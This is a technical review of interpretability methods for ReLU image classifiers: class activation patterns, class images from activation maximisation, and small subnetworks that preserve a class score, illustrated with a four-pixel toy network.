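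Much of the core isn't specific to one digit. Geng and colleagues found that at $\delta = 1$, between 93% and 98% of the gates in each digit's pattern also belonged to the pattern of the most similar other digit. At $\delta = 0.5$, where the pattern gives every unit its more common state, each digit agreed with the most similar other digit on 90% to 93% of the gates. A high overlap within a class can therefore consist largely of gates that don't distinguish that class from others.

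A class pattern can also fail when the class contains distinct groups. In the four-pixel network, suppose A, B and C are the only training images. Three units are off for all of them, and each of the other three is on for one image. The pattern at $\delta = 1$ therefore only requires the first three to be off. All three images follow it, but so does flat grey, which has no edge. At $\delta = 0.6$, the pattern requires all six units to be off, because each is off for at least two of the three images. Only flat images follow this pattern, and none of them are in the class.

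### Guaranteeing a label without fixing the function

Geng and colleagues then tried to prove that every input following a pattern gets the right label. They used Marabou, a program that either finds an input meeting a list of conditions or proves that none exists. For the digit 1 at $\delta = 0.99$, they proved that the network labels every input that follows the pattern as a 1, across the entire input space. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 ones in the test set, or 84%. The 84% that the paper's abstract gives for MNIST is the figure for this digit, which had the highest coverage at that threshold. The lowest was 71%, for the digit 8. The MNIST networks were fully connected, with four or six layers of 256 units.

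The pattern at $\delta = 1$ covers 99% of the ones but doesn't guarantee that the network labels an input "1". Even for inputs within 0.2 of one test image, Marabou could rule out only two of the nine wrong digits. Geng and colleagues could also construct an input that followed the $\delta = 1$ patterns of any two digits, but they proved this impossible at $\delta = 0.99$. The pattern that does guarantee the label "1" includes gates beyond those that nearly all ones share, and about a sixth of the test images of ones don't match it.

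A pattern can also guarantee the label without explaining the score. Each unit it leaves free can be on or off, so one pattern may cover many linear regions with different affine functions. Geng and colleagues illustrate this with a network of six hidden units that sorts 20 points into two classes. In the first class, eight points share one activation pattern and two share another, which differs in one unit. The class pattern fixes the other five units and leaves this one free, so it covers both regions. Geng and colleagues don't report how many units the patterns fix in the larger networks, so we don't know how many functions the proof for the digit 1 covers.

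In the four-pixel network, fixing one gate guarantees the label. If "right minus left" is on at pixels 2 and 3, the score must be above zero, so the network assigns the image to "edge". This also forces "left minus right" to be off at the same position, but leaves the other four units free. A and (0,1,3,2) both follow this pattern, although their effective weights are (0,−1,1,0) and (−1,0,2,−1). The pattern covers nine of the network's 27 regions, each with its own weights. It is a fixed and exact reason for the label, but it doesn't explain the score's value. It also doesn't cover the whole class, because B needs another pattern.

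### Small photographs

Geng and colleagues also tested a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLUs, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They report that no pattern exists at $\delta = 1$, which under their algorithm means that no ReLU had the same state for all training images of a class. The difference from MNIST is unsurprising, because the subject and background of a photograph vary much more than the strokes of a digit, and each unit in a convolutional layer takes input from only one part of the image.

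They therefore used lower thresholds and tried to prove a weaker claim. They took seven images for which the ordinary box was known to contain a misclassified image. For each, they asked whether the network could assign a particular wrong label to any image in the box that also followed the class pattern. The table shows how many of the seven proofs succeeded.

| Largest change to a pixel | $\delta = 0.99$ | $\delta = 0.95$ | $\delta = 0.90$ |
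|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

On MNIST, a similar test at $\delta = 0.99$ succeeded against all nine wrong digits for six of seven images, with changes of up to 0.3. The patterns for photographs evidently exclude some misclassified images. However, Geng and colleagues don't report how many CIFAR-10 images follow these patterns, and only 8% of MNIST images did at $\delta = 0.90$. A proof also succeeds trivially if no image in the box follows the pattern, which becomes more likely as $\delta$ falls. The results therefore don't show that photographs of a class share much of their activation pattern.

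### Sets of likely patterns

A class could also have a list of typical activation patterns instead of one pattern with free units. Chaudhari and Moura (2025), in *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, estimate such lists without running individual images through the network. They model each MNIST digit as a normal distribution with the mean and pixel covariance of its training images, then calculate the probability that each first-layer unit is on.

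If a unit's probability of being active is far enough from one half, the method fixes the unit in its more likely state. It allows both states for the other units and lists all the combinations. For each combination, it repeats the calculation in the next layer, and so on through the network. The result is a set of complete activation patterns, each with its own affine function.

The test network was fully connected, with three hidden layers of 16 units. The measure for each digit was the share of test images whose activation pattern was in that digit's set. The averages in the table give each digit equal weight.

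| Probabilities at which both states remain possible | Lowest share for a digit | Highest share for a digit | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1% | 16% | 6% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 12% | 31% | 18% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 34% | 70% | 44% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 63% | 100% | 83% |

The smallest sets come closest to one typical pattern per class. They miss 94% of the images on average, even though the network has only 48 gates. Geng and colleagues' patterns at $\delta = 0.90$ missed a similar share in a much larger network.

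The largest sets cover most images, but they may be too large to explain anything. Chaudhari and Moura leave at most ten units open per layer, which still allows up to $2^{30}$ patterns, about a billion. They don't report the sets' sizes or how often images of one digit fall into another digit's set. A set could therefore cover a whole class simply because it includes most of the patterns that images of any digit produce.

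### Grouping images by region

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) groups test images by linear region instead of by class and measures, in bits, how much information an image's region gives about its class. Zero bits means that the region gives no information about the class. For the MNIST test set, 3.32 bits would be enough to identify every digit.

They first reduced each MNIST image to ten numbers and trained fully connected networks with three narrow hidden layers. In networks with five or seven units per layer, an image's region carried about 2.0 bits of information about its digit. Regions in these networks often contained several images, so this result shows that images in the same region tend to be of the same digit, though far from always.

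With 25 or 50 units per layer and at least ten input numbers, nearly every test image had its own region. The measure approaches its maximum whatever the network has learned, because a region with only one image always identifies that image's class. The researchers state that nearly every data point also has its own region in convolutional and residual networks. In such networks, only how much the activation patterns overlap can be informative.

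To deal with this problem, they merged regions with similar linear functions from the input to the last hidden layer. With at least ten input numbers and a tolerance of 0.5, merging lowered the measure to between 0.27 and 0.43 bits below its maximum in networks with 15 units per layer. With 50 units per layer, the gap was at most 0.004 bits, because nearly every region still had a distinct function. This is some evidence that different patterns don't just duplicate the same function. But the method never merges regions that differ in a gate of the last hidden layer, and it compares the functions for all units in that layer, so regions it keeps separate could still compute almost the same class score.

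The researchers also tested whether regions match classes only because a network has learned the classes. They trained networks on points in a plane, drawn from seven classes, after randomly shuffling the training labels. The table shows how much information the regions gave about the true classes, out of a maximum of 2.64 bits.

| Units in each of three hidden layers | True training labels | Shuffled training labels |
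|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.95 bits | 1.41 bits |
| 25 | – | 2.43 bits |

The wider network classified only 15.9% of points correctly, close to the rate expected from random guessing among seven equally common classes. Its regions were still highly informative, because points of one class lie near each other and small regions separate them from other classes.

Given this result, two handwritten sevens might share many gates in LeNet-5 even if its weights were random, because the images have many pixels in common. Pei and colleagues didn't compare their count with one from an untrained network, so it doesn't show how much of the overlap comes from learning to recognise sevens.

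### Early and late layers

None of these studies compares the overlap of gates in early layers with that in late layers. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets*, the region gave about 0.95 bits of information about the class after the first layer of the narrow MNIST networks and about 2.0 after the third. This increase doesn't show that gates in the third layer are more closely tied to the class. The information could not have decreased, because the region after the third layer depends on the gates of all three layers.

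Studies of neural collapse found that layer outputs for images of one class become more alike with depth, so these images plausibly share more of their activation pattern in later layers. But two images with nearly equal outputs may still have different patterns, because several units can have pre-activations just above zero for one image and just below zero for the other.

The choice between channels and units matters most in early layers. A channel with 56 × 56 positions has 3,136 units, while one with 7 × 7 positions has 49. An early channel that responds to edges at some angle will probably be active somewhere in almost any photograph, so counting such channels would produce a high overlap even for photographs of different classes. If two photographs show the same terrier in different places, counting units could produce a low overlap.

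### Networks for ImageNet photographs

For networks of this size, Pei and colleagues measured only how many units a few images activate strongly. They rescaled each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1 and counted the units that exceeded 0.75 for at least one of ten randomly chosen images. These made up 1.5% of units in VGG-16, 1.1% in VGG-19 and 0.3% in ResNet-50, all ImageNet networks, compared with 25.7% for ten digits in LeNet-5. Strong activity is rare in the larger networks, but many gates can be on with outputs well below the threshold. Pei and colleagues didn't select the ImageNet images by class or report how many active units the images shared.

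For images of the same class, *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* measured the overlap between selected subnetworks, not between all gates. Studies that compare photographs with images optimised for a class also don't measure the number of shared gates, but how similar the activity is.

A comparison of the gates for two photographs of one ImageNet class would need to include absolute numbers as well as percentages, because in a convolutional layer with 200,704 units, two photographs that agreed on 99% of the gates would still differ in about 2,000.

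## Whether an image optimised for a class is processed like photographs of it

An image optimised for a class can stand in for photographs of the class only if the network processes both in a similar way. Researchers have tested this by comparing the activity that the two produce in each layer. In the main test, on InceptionV1, the activity was similar only in the last third of the layers.

### Making a class image

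Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made class images for a network with five convolutional layers, trained on ImageNet. For each class $c$, they looked for the image $x$ that maximises

$$s_c(x) - \lambda\|x\|^2$$

The first term is the class score. The second is a penalty on the sum of the squared pixel values, which stops the pixels from growing without limit, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The network's training data had an average of zero, so an image of zeros stood for the average photograph. Simonyan and colleagues started from zeros and followed the gradient uphill, which amounts to repeating the step

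$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\big(g_c(x) - 2\lambda x\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_c(x)$ stands for the effective weights at the current image. They then added the average training image to the result. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the same rule without the penalty, and points out that it finds only a local maximum and that the user has to choose the step size and when to stop.

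Simonyan and colleagues maximised a class's score before the softmax, because the probability after the softmax can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. The drawback is that this procedure does not keep the other scores low.

Later methods usually start from random noise and add further restrictions. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) traces their history. Some researchers blurred the image during optimisation or penalised abrupt local changes. Others shifted, scaled or rotated it slightly at each step, so that it had to work in all these versions. The method that became standard (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) builds the image from waves of different frequencies instead of single pixels, which reduces fine-grained noise. MACO, from *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), fixes the strength of each wave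 at a level typical of natural images and adjusts only its phase, which determines where its peaks fall. Generative models trained on photographs give more realistic results but make it unclear which details come from the classifier and which from the generative model.

*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) treats a class image as a "prototype", a typical example of the class. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also treated such images as evidence of what causes a network's output. For example, if grass appears in most photographs of cows but doesn't raise the score for "cow", it should be missing from the class image.

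### Why the image has its own activation pattern

With Simonyan and colleagues' penalty, we can work out what the finished image contains. Suppose the steps end inside a linear region $r$, where the class score is $w_r^\top x + b_r$. The steps stop when the gradient of the penalised score, $w_r - 2\lambda x$, reaches zero, which happens at

$$x^* = \frac{w_r}{2\lambda}$$

Before the average image is added back, the class image is therefore a rescaled picture of the effective weights in its own region. Photographs of the class lie in other regions, and the calculation doesn't use the weights of those regions.

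In the four-pixel network, we take flat grey (1.5 for every pixel) as the average image and set $\lambda = 2/3$. The steps can't start from flat grey, because all gates are off there and the gradient is zero. They can start from slightly noisy grey, and the noise determines which of six images they end at. Three of these images are in the table, and the other three are their negatives, with light and dark swapped.

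| Class image | Score | Units that are on |
|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 3, 0, 2.25) | 7.5 | right minus left at pixels 1–2 and 3–4, left minus right at 2–3 |
| (0.75, 1.5, 3, 0.75) | 4.5 | right minus left at pixels 1–2 and 2–3, left minus right at 3–4 |
| (0.75, 3, 1.5, 0.75) | 4.5 | right minus left at pixels 1–2, left minus right at 2–3 and 3–4 |

Image A scores 3 through the "right minus left" unit at pixels 2 and 3. Only the second image in the table switches that unit on, so a user who got one of the other two would not see how A got its score. Each of the three images in the table switches on three units, while A, B and C each need only one.

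Optimisation also tends to push responses beyond the range that photographs produce. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which used a model of brain responses rather than a ReLU classifier, an optimised face activated the modelled face area about four times as strongly as a photograph did. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found a large gap between responses to optimised images and to photographs in ResNet-50. The gap was smaller in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial perturbations, where a few photographs activated some units slightly more than the optimised images did.

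### Comparing layers

A class image could have unusual gates and still produce activity similar to that of photographs. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues took ten random ImageNet classes and made ten images for each with the 2017 method, maximising the class score of InceptionV1. They ran these images and the validation photographs through the network, leaving out photographs it misclassified, and recorded the values in 138 layers and sublayers.

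For each layer, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between pairs of images. This measure ranks all the values in the layer from lowest to highest for each image and correlates the two rankings. It equals 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers averaged three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class ($r_{\text{same}}$), two photographs of different classes ($r_{\text{diff}}$), and a class image with a photograph of its class ($r_{\text{opt}}$). They then rescaled the last average:

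$$\text{similarity} = \frac{r_{\text{opt}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

On this scale, 1 means that a class image resembles a photograph of its class as much as another photograph of that class does, and 0 means that it resembles the photograph no more than a photograph of a different class does.

The similarity stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. So in most of the network, an optimised cat image produced activity no closer to that of a cat photograph than a pizza photograph did. Two other measures, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

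The optimised images might be processed differently simply because they are unfamiliar to the network, so Geirhos and colleagues recalculated both ends of the scale with photographs from two other collections: ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for networks, and NINCO, which contains only things outside ImageNet's classes. Two photographs of one NINCO class still resembled each other more than a class image resembled ImageNet photographs of its class, except in the last few layers.

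This rules out the idea that any unfamiliar image would do as badly. However, the control pairs two unfamiliar NINCO photographs, whereas the original test pairs an unfamiliar image with a familiar one. Pairing an ImageNet-V2 photograph with an ImageNet photograph of the same class would match the original test more closely. Geirhos and colleagues also acknowledge that the optimised images may simply be much further from ImageNet photographs than NINCO photographs are.

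### Activity, gates and positions

The test compares the activity of units, although it is often described as a comparison of paths. If three units have values (−1, 1, 2) before a ReLU for one image and (1, 2, 3) for another, their rank correlation is 1, even though the first unit's gate is off for the first image and on for the second. The correlation also does not account for how much each unit affects the class score. In a ResNet-50 example from Görgün and colleagues, a channel responds strongly to the background of an animal photograph, although the background is irrelevant to the later, ear-detecting unit they are studying. Differences in such channels would lower the correlation without affecting the explanation.

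Positions also matter. InceptionV1's largest layer has 802,816 values, which is 64 channels at 112 × 112 positions, and the test compares them position by position. The four-pixel network shows the effect:

| Pair | Correlation over the six units | Correlation over the two channels |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | −0.2 | 1 |
| A and B | −0.2 | −1 |

A resembles C no more than it resembles B when they are compared unit by unit, although A and C are identical when compared channel by channel. Görgün and colleagues point out that class images made with the standard method often repeat an object's parts all over the picture. A photograph normally shows them in one place, so some of the unit-by-unit difference between A and C could come from the layout of the images rather than from the features the network detects in them.

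Photographs of the same class also differ in layout, so the upper end of the scale allows for this to some extent. But in early layers, two photographs of terriers may be hardly more alike than a photograph of a terrier and one of a church. The scale then divides by a very small number, so a similarity of 0 means little. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the gap between the two averages was below 0.01, and they accept that a class image may differ from photographs in low-level features. They base their argument on the middle layers, whose units respond to textures and parts of objects. Comparing channel averages in those layers would show how much of the difference is due to layout.

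The rise in the last third also has more than one possible explanation. The network may recognise similar features in the class image and the photographs. The rise could also occur because InceptionV1 averages each channel over all positions shortly before the class scores, which removes differences in layout, and because the optimisation forces the class score to be high. Geirhos and colleagues caution that different paths can produce similar activity in late layers.

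Passing the test wouldn't prove that a class image is a good explanation either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass. All cows in the training data stand on grass, and the visualisation shows a realistic cow on grass. The network could process this image exactly like a photograph, but the image would still mislead people about what the unit detects. They also note that results might differ in networks other than InceptionV1.

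### What the highest and lowest points reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether better optimisation could solve the problem in principle. They considered functions $f$ whose inputs and outputs all lie between 0 and 1. In their analysis, a visualisation gives an input where $f$ is highest, an input where it is lowest, and the values of $f$ there, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. They then asked how well someone can predict $f$ at other inputs from this information.

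Always guessing the value halfway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ gives an error of at most half the range. The theorem states that no other rule can guarantee anything better. Let $D$ be any rule that turns the visualisation into a prediction for every input. For every $f$ there is a function $f'$ with the same visualisation such that

$$\max_x |f'(x) - D(x)| \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

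Knowing that $f$ is piecewise affine, or that a neural network computes it, doesn't help, because $f'$ can be of the same kind.

The proof constructs two functions that share a visualisation but differ as much as possible in between. With one input, two small ReLU networks are enough:

$$f_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1), \qquad f_2(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$$

| $x$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
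|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1(x)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $f_2(x)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both functions have a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$. At $x = 0.5$, $f_1$ is 0 and $f_2$ is 1, so any single guess is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The same two functions prove a second theorem, that the visualisation can't guarantee a correct answer even to whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

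Two image networks can also give their highest and lowest scores to the same images but score another image differently. On four pixels, the network $1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 + x_4 - x_3)$ reaches its highest score, 9, at (0,3,0,3) and its lowest, 0, on a black image, just like the edge network. But it gives image A a score of 0, while the edge network gives it 3.

The problem can arise even without gates. The affine functions $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$ are both lowest at (0,1) and highest at (1,0), yet they give 1 and 0 at (1,1). Geirhos and colleagues remark that regularisation could help with affine functions, which fits the formula $x^* = w_r/(2\lambda)$. Simonyan and colleagues' class image reveals all the weights of a score that has only one region, but in a ReLU network it reveals the weights of just one region out of a great many.

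The theorem shows that a visualisation comes with no guarantee, but not that it is never informative. The error in the theorem is the largest over all inputs, including random noise, so a prediction rule could fail by this standard and still work on every photograph. The theorem also doesn't establish how often training produces functions like $f'$. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but leave open how likely they are. They did build such a case deliberately, by altering InceptionV1 so that its class units showed unrelated visualisations, and its accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

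They therefore recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them. They also suggest always combining it with other methods, including photographs from the dataset.

### What people can predict

Borowski (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether optimised images help people predict a channel's response. Participants saw optimised images for the channel and then chose which of two photographs activated it strongly. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is clear evidence that the images carry information about the channel, although the choice was relatively easy because one photograph in each pair had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. Participants were more accurate, faster and more confident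 when they saw strongly activating photographs instead of optimised images.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann (2021) tested the causal claim more directly by asking people to predict how covering part of a photograph would change a unit's activation. They were right 68% of the time with optimised images and 60% with no images. Simpler visualisations helped about as much, so the experiment provides no evidence that optimisation is particularly good at isolating causes.

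*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) extended the comparison to more networks. Optimised images helped people considerably more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial perturbations than for an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs still helped far more than optimised images for every network tested.

Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction between these results and their theorems, because a person's guesses can happen to fit the functions that training produces. They add that nobody can currently tell in advance which units this will hold for. The experiments mostly concern units inside the network, so they are only indirect evidence about class images, and they apply only the prediction test, not the use test.

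Geirhos and colleagues optimised images for 84 units of InceptionV1, starting from photographs that already activated each unit strongly. At every step, they measured the angle by which the gradient turned. In a ReLU network, the gradient turns only when the image crosses into a linear region with different effective weights. People had found units easier to interpret if the gradient turned less at the start (a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and interpretability). The correlation was weaker over all 512 steps, and they found no relationship between interpretability and how far the whole optimisation strayed from a straight line. The finding, which they regard as preliminary, suggests that people understand a unit better if its effective weights stay similar around the photographs that activate it.

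### Starting from a photograph

If a class image made from noise ends up far from any photograph, an obvious remedy is to start from a photograph and stay close to it. Nguyen and colleagues' pictures for clusters of photographs began from blurred averages. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) begins from a single photograph $x_0$ and maximises

$$s_c(x) - \lambda\,\|f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x_0)\|$$

Here $f_\ell(x)$ is the activity of a chosen layer, usually an early one, so the penalty keeps this activity close to its value for the photograph. At each step, the method applies the same 16 random crops, with added noise, to both images and averages the results. This produces an exaggerated version of the photograph. For example, when a network had mistaken a barber shop for a truck, the exaggerated version showed that it had taken a wrinkled curtain for the truck's side.

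The researchers repeated Geirhos and colleagues' comparison using Pearson correlation averaged over all layers. Images made from noise again scored poorly. With a moderate penalty, the accentuated images resembled photographs of the class more, by this measure, than those photographs resembled one another. The researchers call such images "supernatural" and conclude that the network processes them through a natural circuit.

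The result is less independent than the original test, because the method starts from a photograph and the penalty directly favours similar activity. Averaging over layers can also hide poor agreement in some of them. With a strong penalty, for example, similarity was excellent in early layers but got worse in later ones. The researchers also found that accentuated images can follow paths typical of other photographs of the class instead of the one they started from, so natural activity doesn't guarantee a faithful account of the original photograph.

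In the four-pixel network, an optimisation with $\lambda = 2/3$ that starts from A ends at (2.25, 0, 3, 0.75), and the unit that A relies on stays on throughout. If it starts from B, it ends at (0.75, 3, 0, 2.25) and keeps B's unit on. But in each case, two other units switch on and supply 4.5 of the final score of 7.5. A penalty on changes in activity would limit such additions.

Optimising a photograph for a class can change it drastically. Accentuating "school bus" in a picture of an iguana produced bus-like features, although the network had detected none in the original. The researchers therefore add a mask that shows the changes only where a separate heat map indicates evidence for the class in the original photograph.

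The researchers also asked people to predict which of two similar photographs would strongly activate a unit. Accuracy was 58.4% with accentuated images, 55.9% with strongly activating photographs and 50.3% with no explanation. They report a significant advantage for accentuation (p = 0.021), but each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so any lead over photographs is small.

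Even if the method works as intended, it produces one image per photograph. Each image explains why that photograph got its score, so the method does not provide a single image that explains the class.

### Matching the activity of photographs

Other recent methods keep the single class image but try to make the activity it produces more natural. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes Prototype Generation, which aims to produce more natural paths by restricting the image only weakly. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared class images with photographs in a network's intermediate layers and found that MACO's images were closer to the photographs than those made with the 2017 method. However, the network was a vision transformer, and MACO's images could still be further from photographs than photographs are from one another.

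Görgün and colleagues go furthest, by no longer maximising the class score. Their method, VITAL, takes photographs of the class and records the activity of each channel in several layers. It sorts the channel's values over all positions and averages the sorted lists across the photographs. It then adjusts the new image until its own sorted values match. For a channel with $n$ positions, the error to minimise is

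$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z_{(i)} - \bar z_{(i)}\big)^2$$

where $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value for the new image and $\bar z_{(i)}$ is the average $i$-th smallest value for the photographs. Sorting discards the positions, so the image has to activate each channel as strongly as photographs do, but not in the same places.

The table shows how often each network assigned a class image to the intended class.

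| Network | 2017 method | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.3% | 29.4% | 99.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 15.5% | 9.2% | 99.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1% | 66.1% | 100.0% |

The low figures are surprising because the two older methods explicitly maximise the class score. They evidently raise the scores of other classes as well, which Görgün and colleagues attribute to irrelevant features in the images. In a map of the last hidden layer's activity for photographs of five dog breeds, the images made with the 2017 method gathered at one point, away from all the photographs. VITAL's images fell in the middle of the correct breeds' clusters. The 58 participants in a study also recognised the classes more easily in VITAL's images.

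VITAL shows that one image can produce both activity similar to that of photographs and the right label. But the method again optimises for this similarity, and the image no longer shows only what raises the score. If most cows in the reference photographs stand on grass, matching their activity can put grass into the image. Görgün and colleagues can reduce this effect by weighting activity by its relevance, but their standard procedure for class images uses unweighted activity.

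Averaging over the reference photographs can also create a mixture that none of them contains. With A, B and C as references in the four-pixel network, the averaged lists are (0,0,2) for "right minus left" and (0,0,1) for "left minus right". The image (0,2,1,1) matches both lists exactly and has the correct score of 3, but it relies on both filters, while A, B and C each rely on only one. Taking the references from one group at a time would avoid the mixture, but the class would then need several images.

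## Whether a small subnetwork that keeps the class score shows what the network used

Researchers can run a subnetwork on the photographs themselves, so this kind of explanation doesn't depend on an artificial image resembling them. But if a tenth of the network gives a photograph the same label as the whole, that doesn't show that the whole network used only that tenth. Deleting units changes the inputs of the units that remain, and some that were inactive in the full network may switch on.

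### Fitting a subnetwork to one photograph

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, attach a number $\lambda$ to every channel of a trained network and multiply the channel's whole output by it. They call these numbers control gates. Unlike the gate of a ReLU, which is 0 or 1, such a multiplier can take any value from 0 to 10, and the researchers fit it separately for each image. A multiplier of 0 deletes the channel, and one above 1 strengthens it. For an image $x$, they look for the set of multipliers $\Lambda$ that minimises

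$$-\sum_i p_i(x)\,\log q_i(x;\Lambda) \;+\; \gamma\sum_k |\lambda_k|, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the full network gives to class $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability after the multipliers are applied. The first term is the distillation loss, which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree. It is named after a technique in which a small network learns to copy the outputs of a large one. The second term is a sparsity penalty, which pushes each multiplier toward zero unless shrinking it would raise the first term by more than it lowers the penalty. The method does not use the true label, so it also finds a subnetwork for a photograph that the network misclassifies.

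All multipliers start at 1. Gradient descent then takes 30 steps, and the researchers keep the best set of multipliers that leaves the network's top class unchanged. If every set changes the top class, they count every channel as critical. The table gives their results on ImageNet. The figures for AlexNet and ResNet-50 come from the supplementary material by Wang, Su and colleagues. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose true class is among the five highest-scoring classes.

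| Network | Channels kept per image | Top-5 accuracy, full network | Top-5 accuracy, subnetworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 22.4% | 78.7% | 77.2% |
| VGG-16 | 13.5% | 90.0% | 88.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 12.0% | 92.6% | 89.1% |

For VGG-16, this means dropping about 87% of the channels, which leaves about 570 of 4,224. Top-1 accuracy doesn't change, but the selection rule guarantees that.

The size of the subnetwork also depends on the procedure. With the published settings ($\gamma$ = 0.05, a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9), the penalty alone takes 29 of the 30 steps to lower the multiplier of a channel with no effect from 1 to 0. Stopping a little earlier would leave many more channels in the subnetwork.

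Wang and colleagues also deleted the selected channels from the full VGG-16, starting with those that had the largest multipliers. Deleting the top 1% of each image's selected channels, about six channels, cut accuracy by 34%, and deleting all the selected channels reduced it almost to zero. This is good evidence that the selected channels matter for the image. But the researchers don't compare this with deleting the channels selected for another image of the same class, so we can't tell whether the channels matter for the image in particular or for the class as a whole.

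### Similarity within and between classes

Wang and colleagues tested whether images of one class get similar multipliers by clustering 50,000 validation photographs, using the multipliers of one layer at a time. The clusters matched the classes better in late layers than in early ones. The researchers also altered photographs slightly so that VGG-16 mistook them for another class. The early multipliers of these altered photographs resembled those of the originals, while their late multipliers resembled those of the class the network now assigned. The late multipliers therefore follow the network's label more than the picture's content, partly because the method requires the multipliers to preserve that label.

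The researchers also clustered the photographs within a class, using the multipliers of all layers. For "tench", a freshwater fish, one cluster showed the fish from the side, another showed anglers crouching with their catch, and a third contained difficult pictures, including one turned on its side. For "car wheel", one cluster showed single wheels from the front and another showed wheels with the body of the car. Across 100 classes, people compared two groupings and judged which put more similar pictures together. They preferred the clusters based on multipliers in 52% of cases and those based on the activity of the last pooling layer in 22%, and saw no difference in the rest.

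These clusters are consistent with a class needing several explanations, but they don't establish that it does, because nobody tested whether the subnetworks from one cluster fail on the photographs in another.

A network can also learn to choose a subnetwork for each image. In *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) add a filter-selecting module to each layer and use class labels to train its selections to depend on the class. If images of one class share a path in such a network, they do so because of this training, so the result isn't evidence about ordinary networks.

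### From one image to a class

Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, selected one subnetwork for a whole class from a VGG-16 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For each filter, they multiplied its average activity on images of the class by the sensitivity of the class score to the filter's output. In each of the last six convolutional layers, they kept the 52 of 512 filters with the largest products. They kept all filters in earlier layers. They also set the constants in the final layer to zero, but didn't retrain anything.

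On average, the subnetwork for a class accepted 98.6% of the images of that class and 11.0% of all other images. The other classes together have nine times as many images, so about half of the images it accepts would belong to other classes. With 1,000 images per class, for example, it would accept 986 images of its own class and about 990 of the others. Yu and colleagues don't say whether they tested the subnetworks on images they hadn't used to select the filters.

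They also describe the subnetworks of different classes as almost exclusive. Ten classes with 52 filters each would need 520, more than a layer has, so some classes must share filters. Their detailed comparison covers only cats and dogs in one layer. Still, the result suggests that a small, fixed set of late filters is enough to recognise most images in a CIFAR-10 class. They kept all the early filters, so the result doesn't show that images of the class take similar paths through the first half of the network.

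Instead of averaging activity, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, set one objective for a group of images. They call the selected subnetwork a datapath. If $p(x)$ is the network's prediction for an image and $p(x;S)$ is the prediction using only the set $S$ of units, they look for the set that minimises

$$\sum_{k}\big(p(x_k)-p(x_k;S)\big)^2 + \lambda\,|S|^2$$

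where $|S|$ is the number of units in the set and $\lambda$ is now the strength of the penalty on size. With a single image, the sum has one term.

We can apply this objective to the channels of the four-pixel network, using the class score as the prediction. Keeping both channels gives no error for A, B and C, so the total is $4\lambda$. Keeping only "right minus left" makes B's score wrong by 3, so the total is $9+\lambda$. Keeping both is therefore best if $\lambda$ is below 3. If $\lambda$ is between 3 and 18, the best class subnetwork contains only the channel that A and C use, and it doesn't explain B's score. The choice of $\lambda$ can therefore exclude the channel that a small group of images uses, even though the network scores those images as highly as the others.

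An exact search would take far too long, so Liu and colleagues select whole channels, one layer at a time, using each channel's gradient to estimate the effect of deleting it. For each layer, they assume that all other layers are intact. They then combine the selections, but judge the result by inspecting examples and don't report how often the combined subnetwork keeps the prediction.

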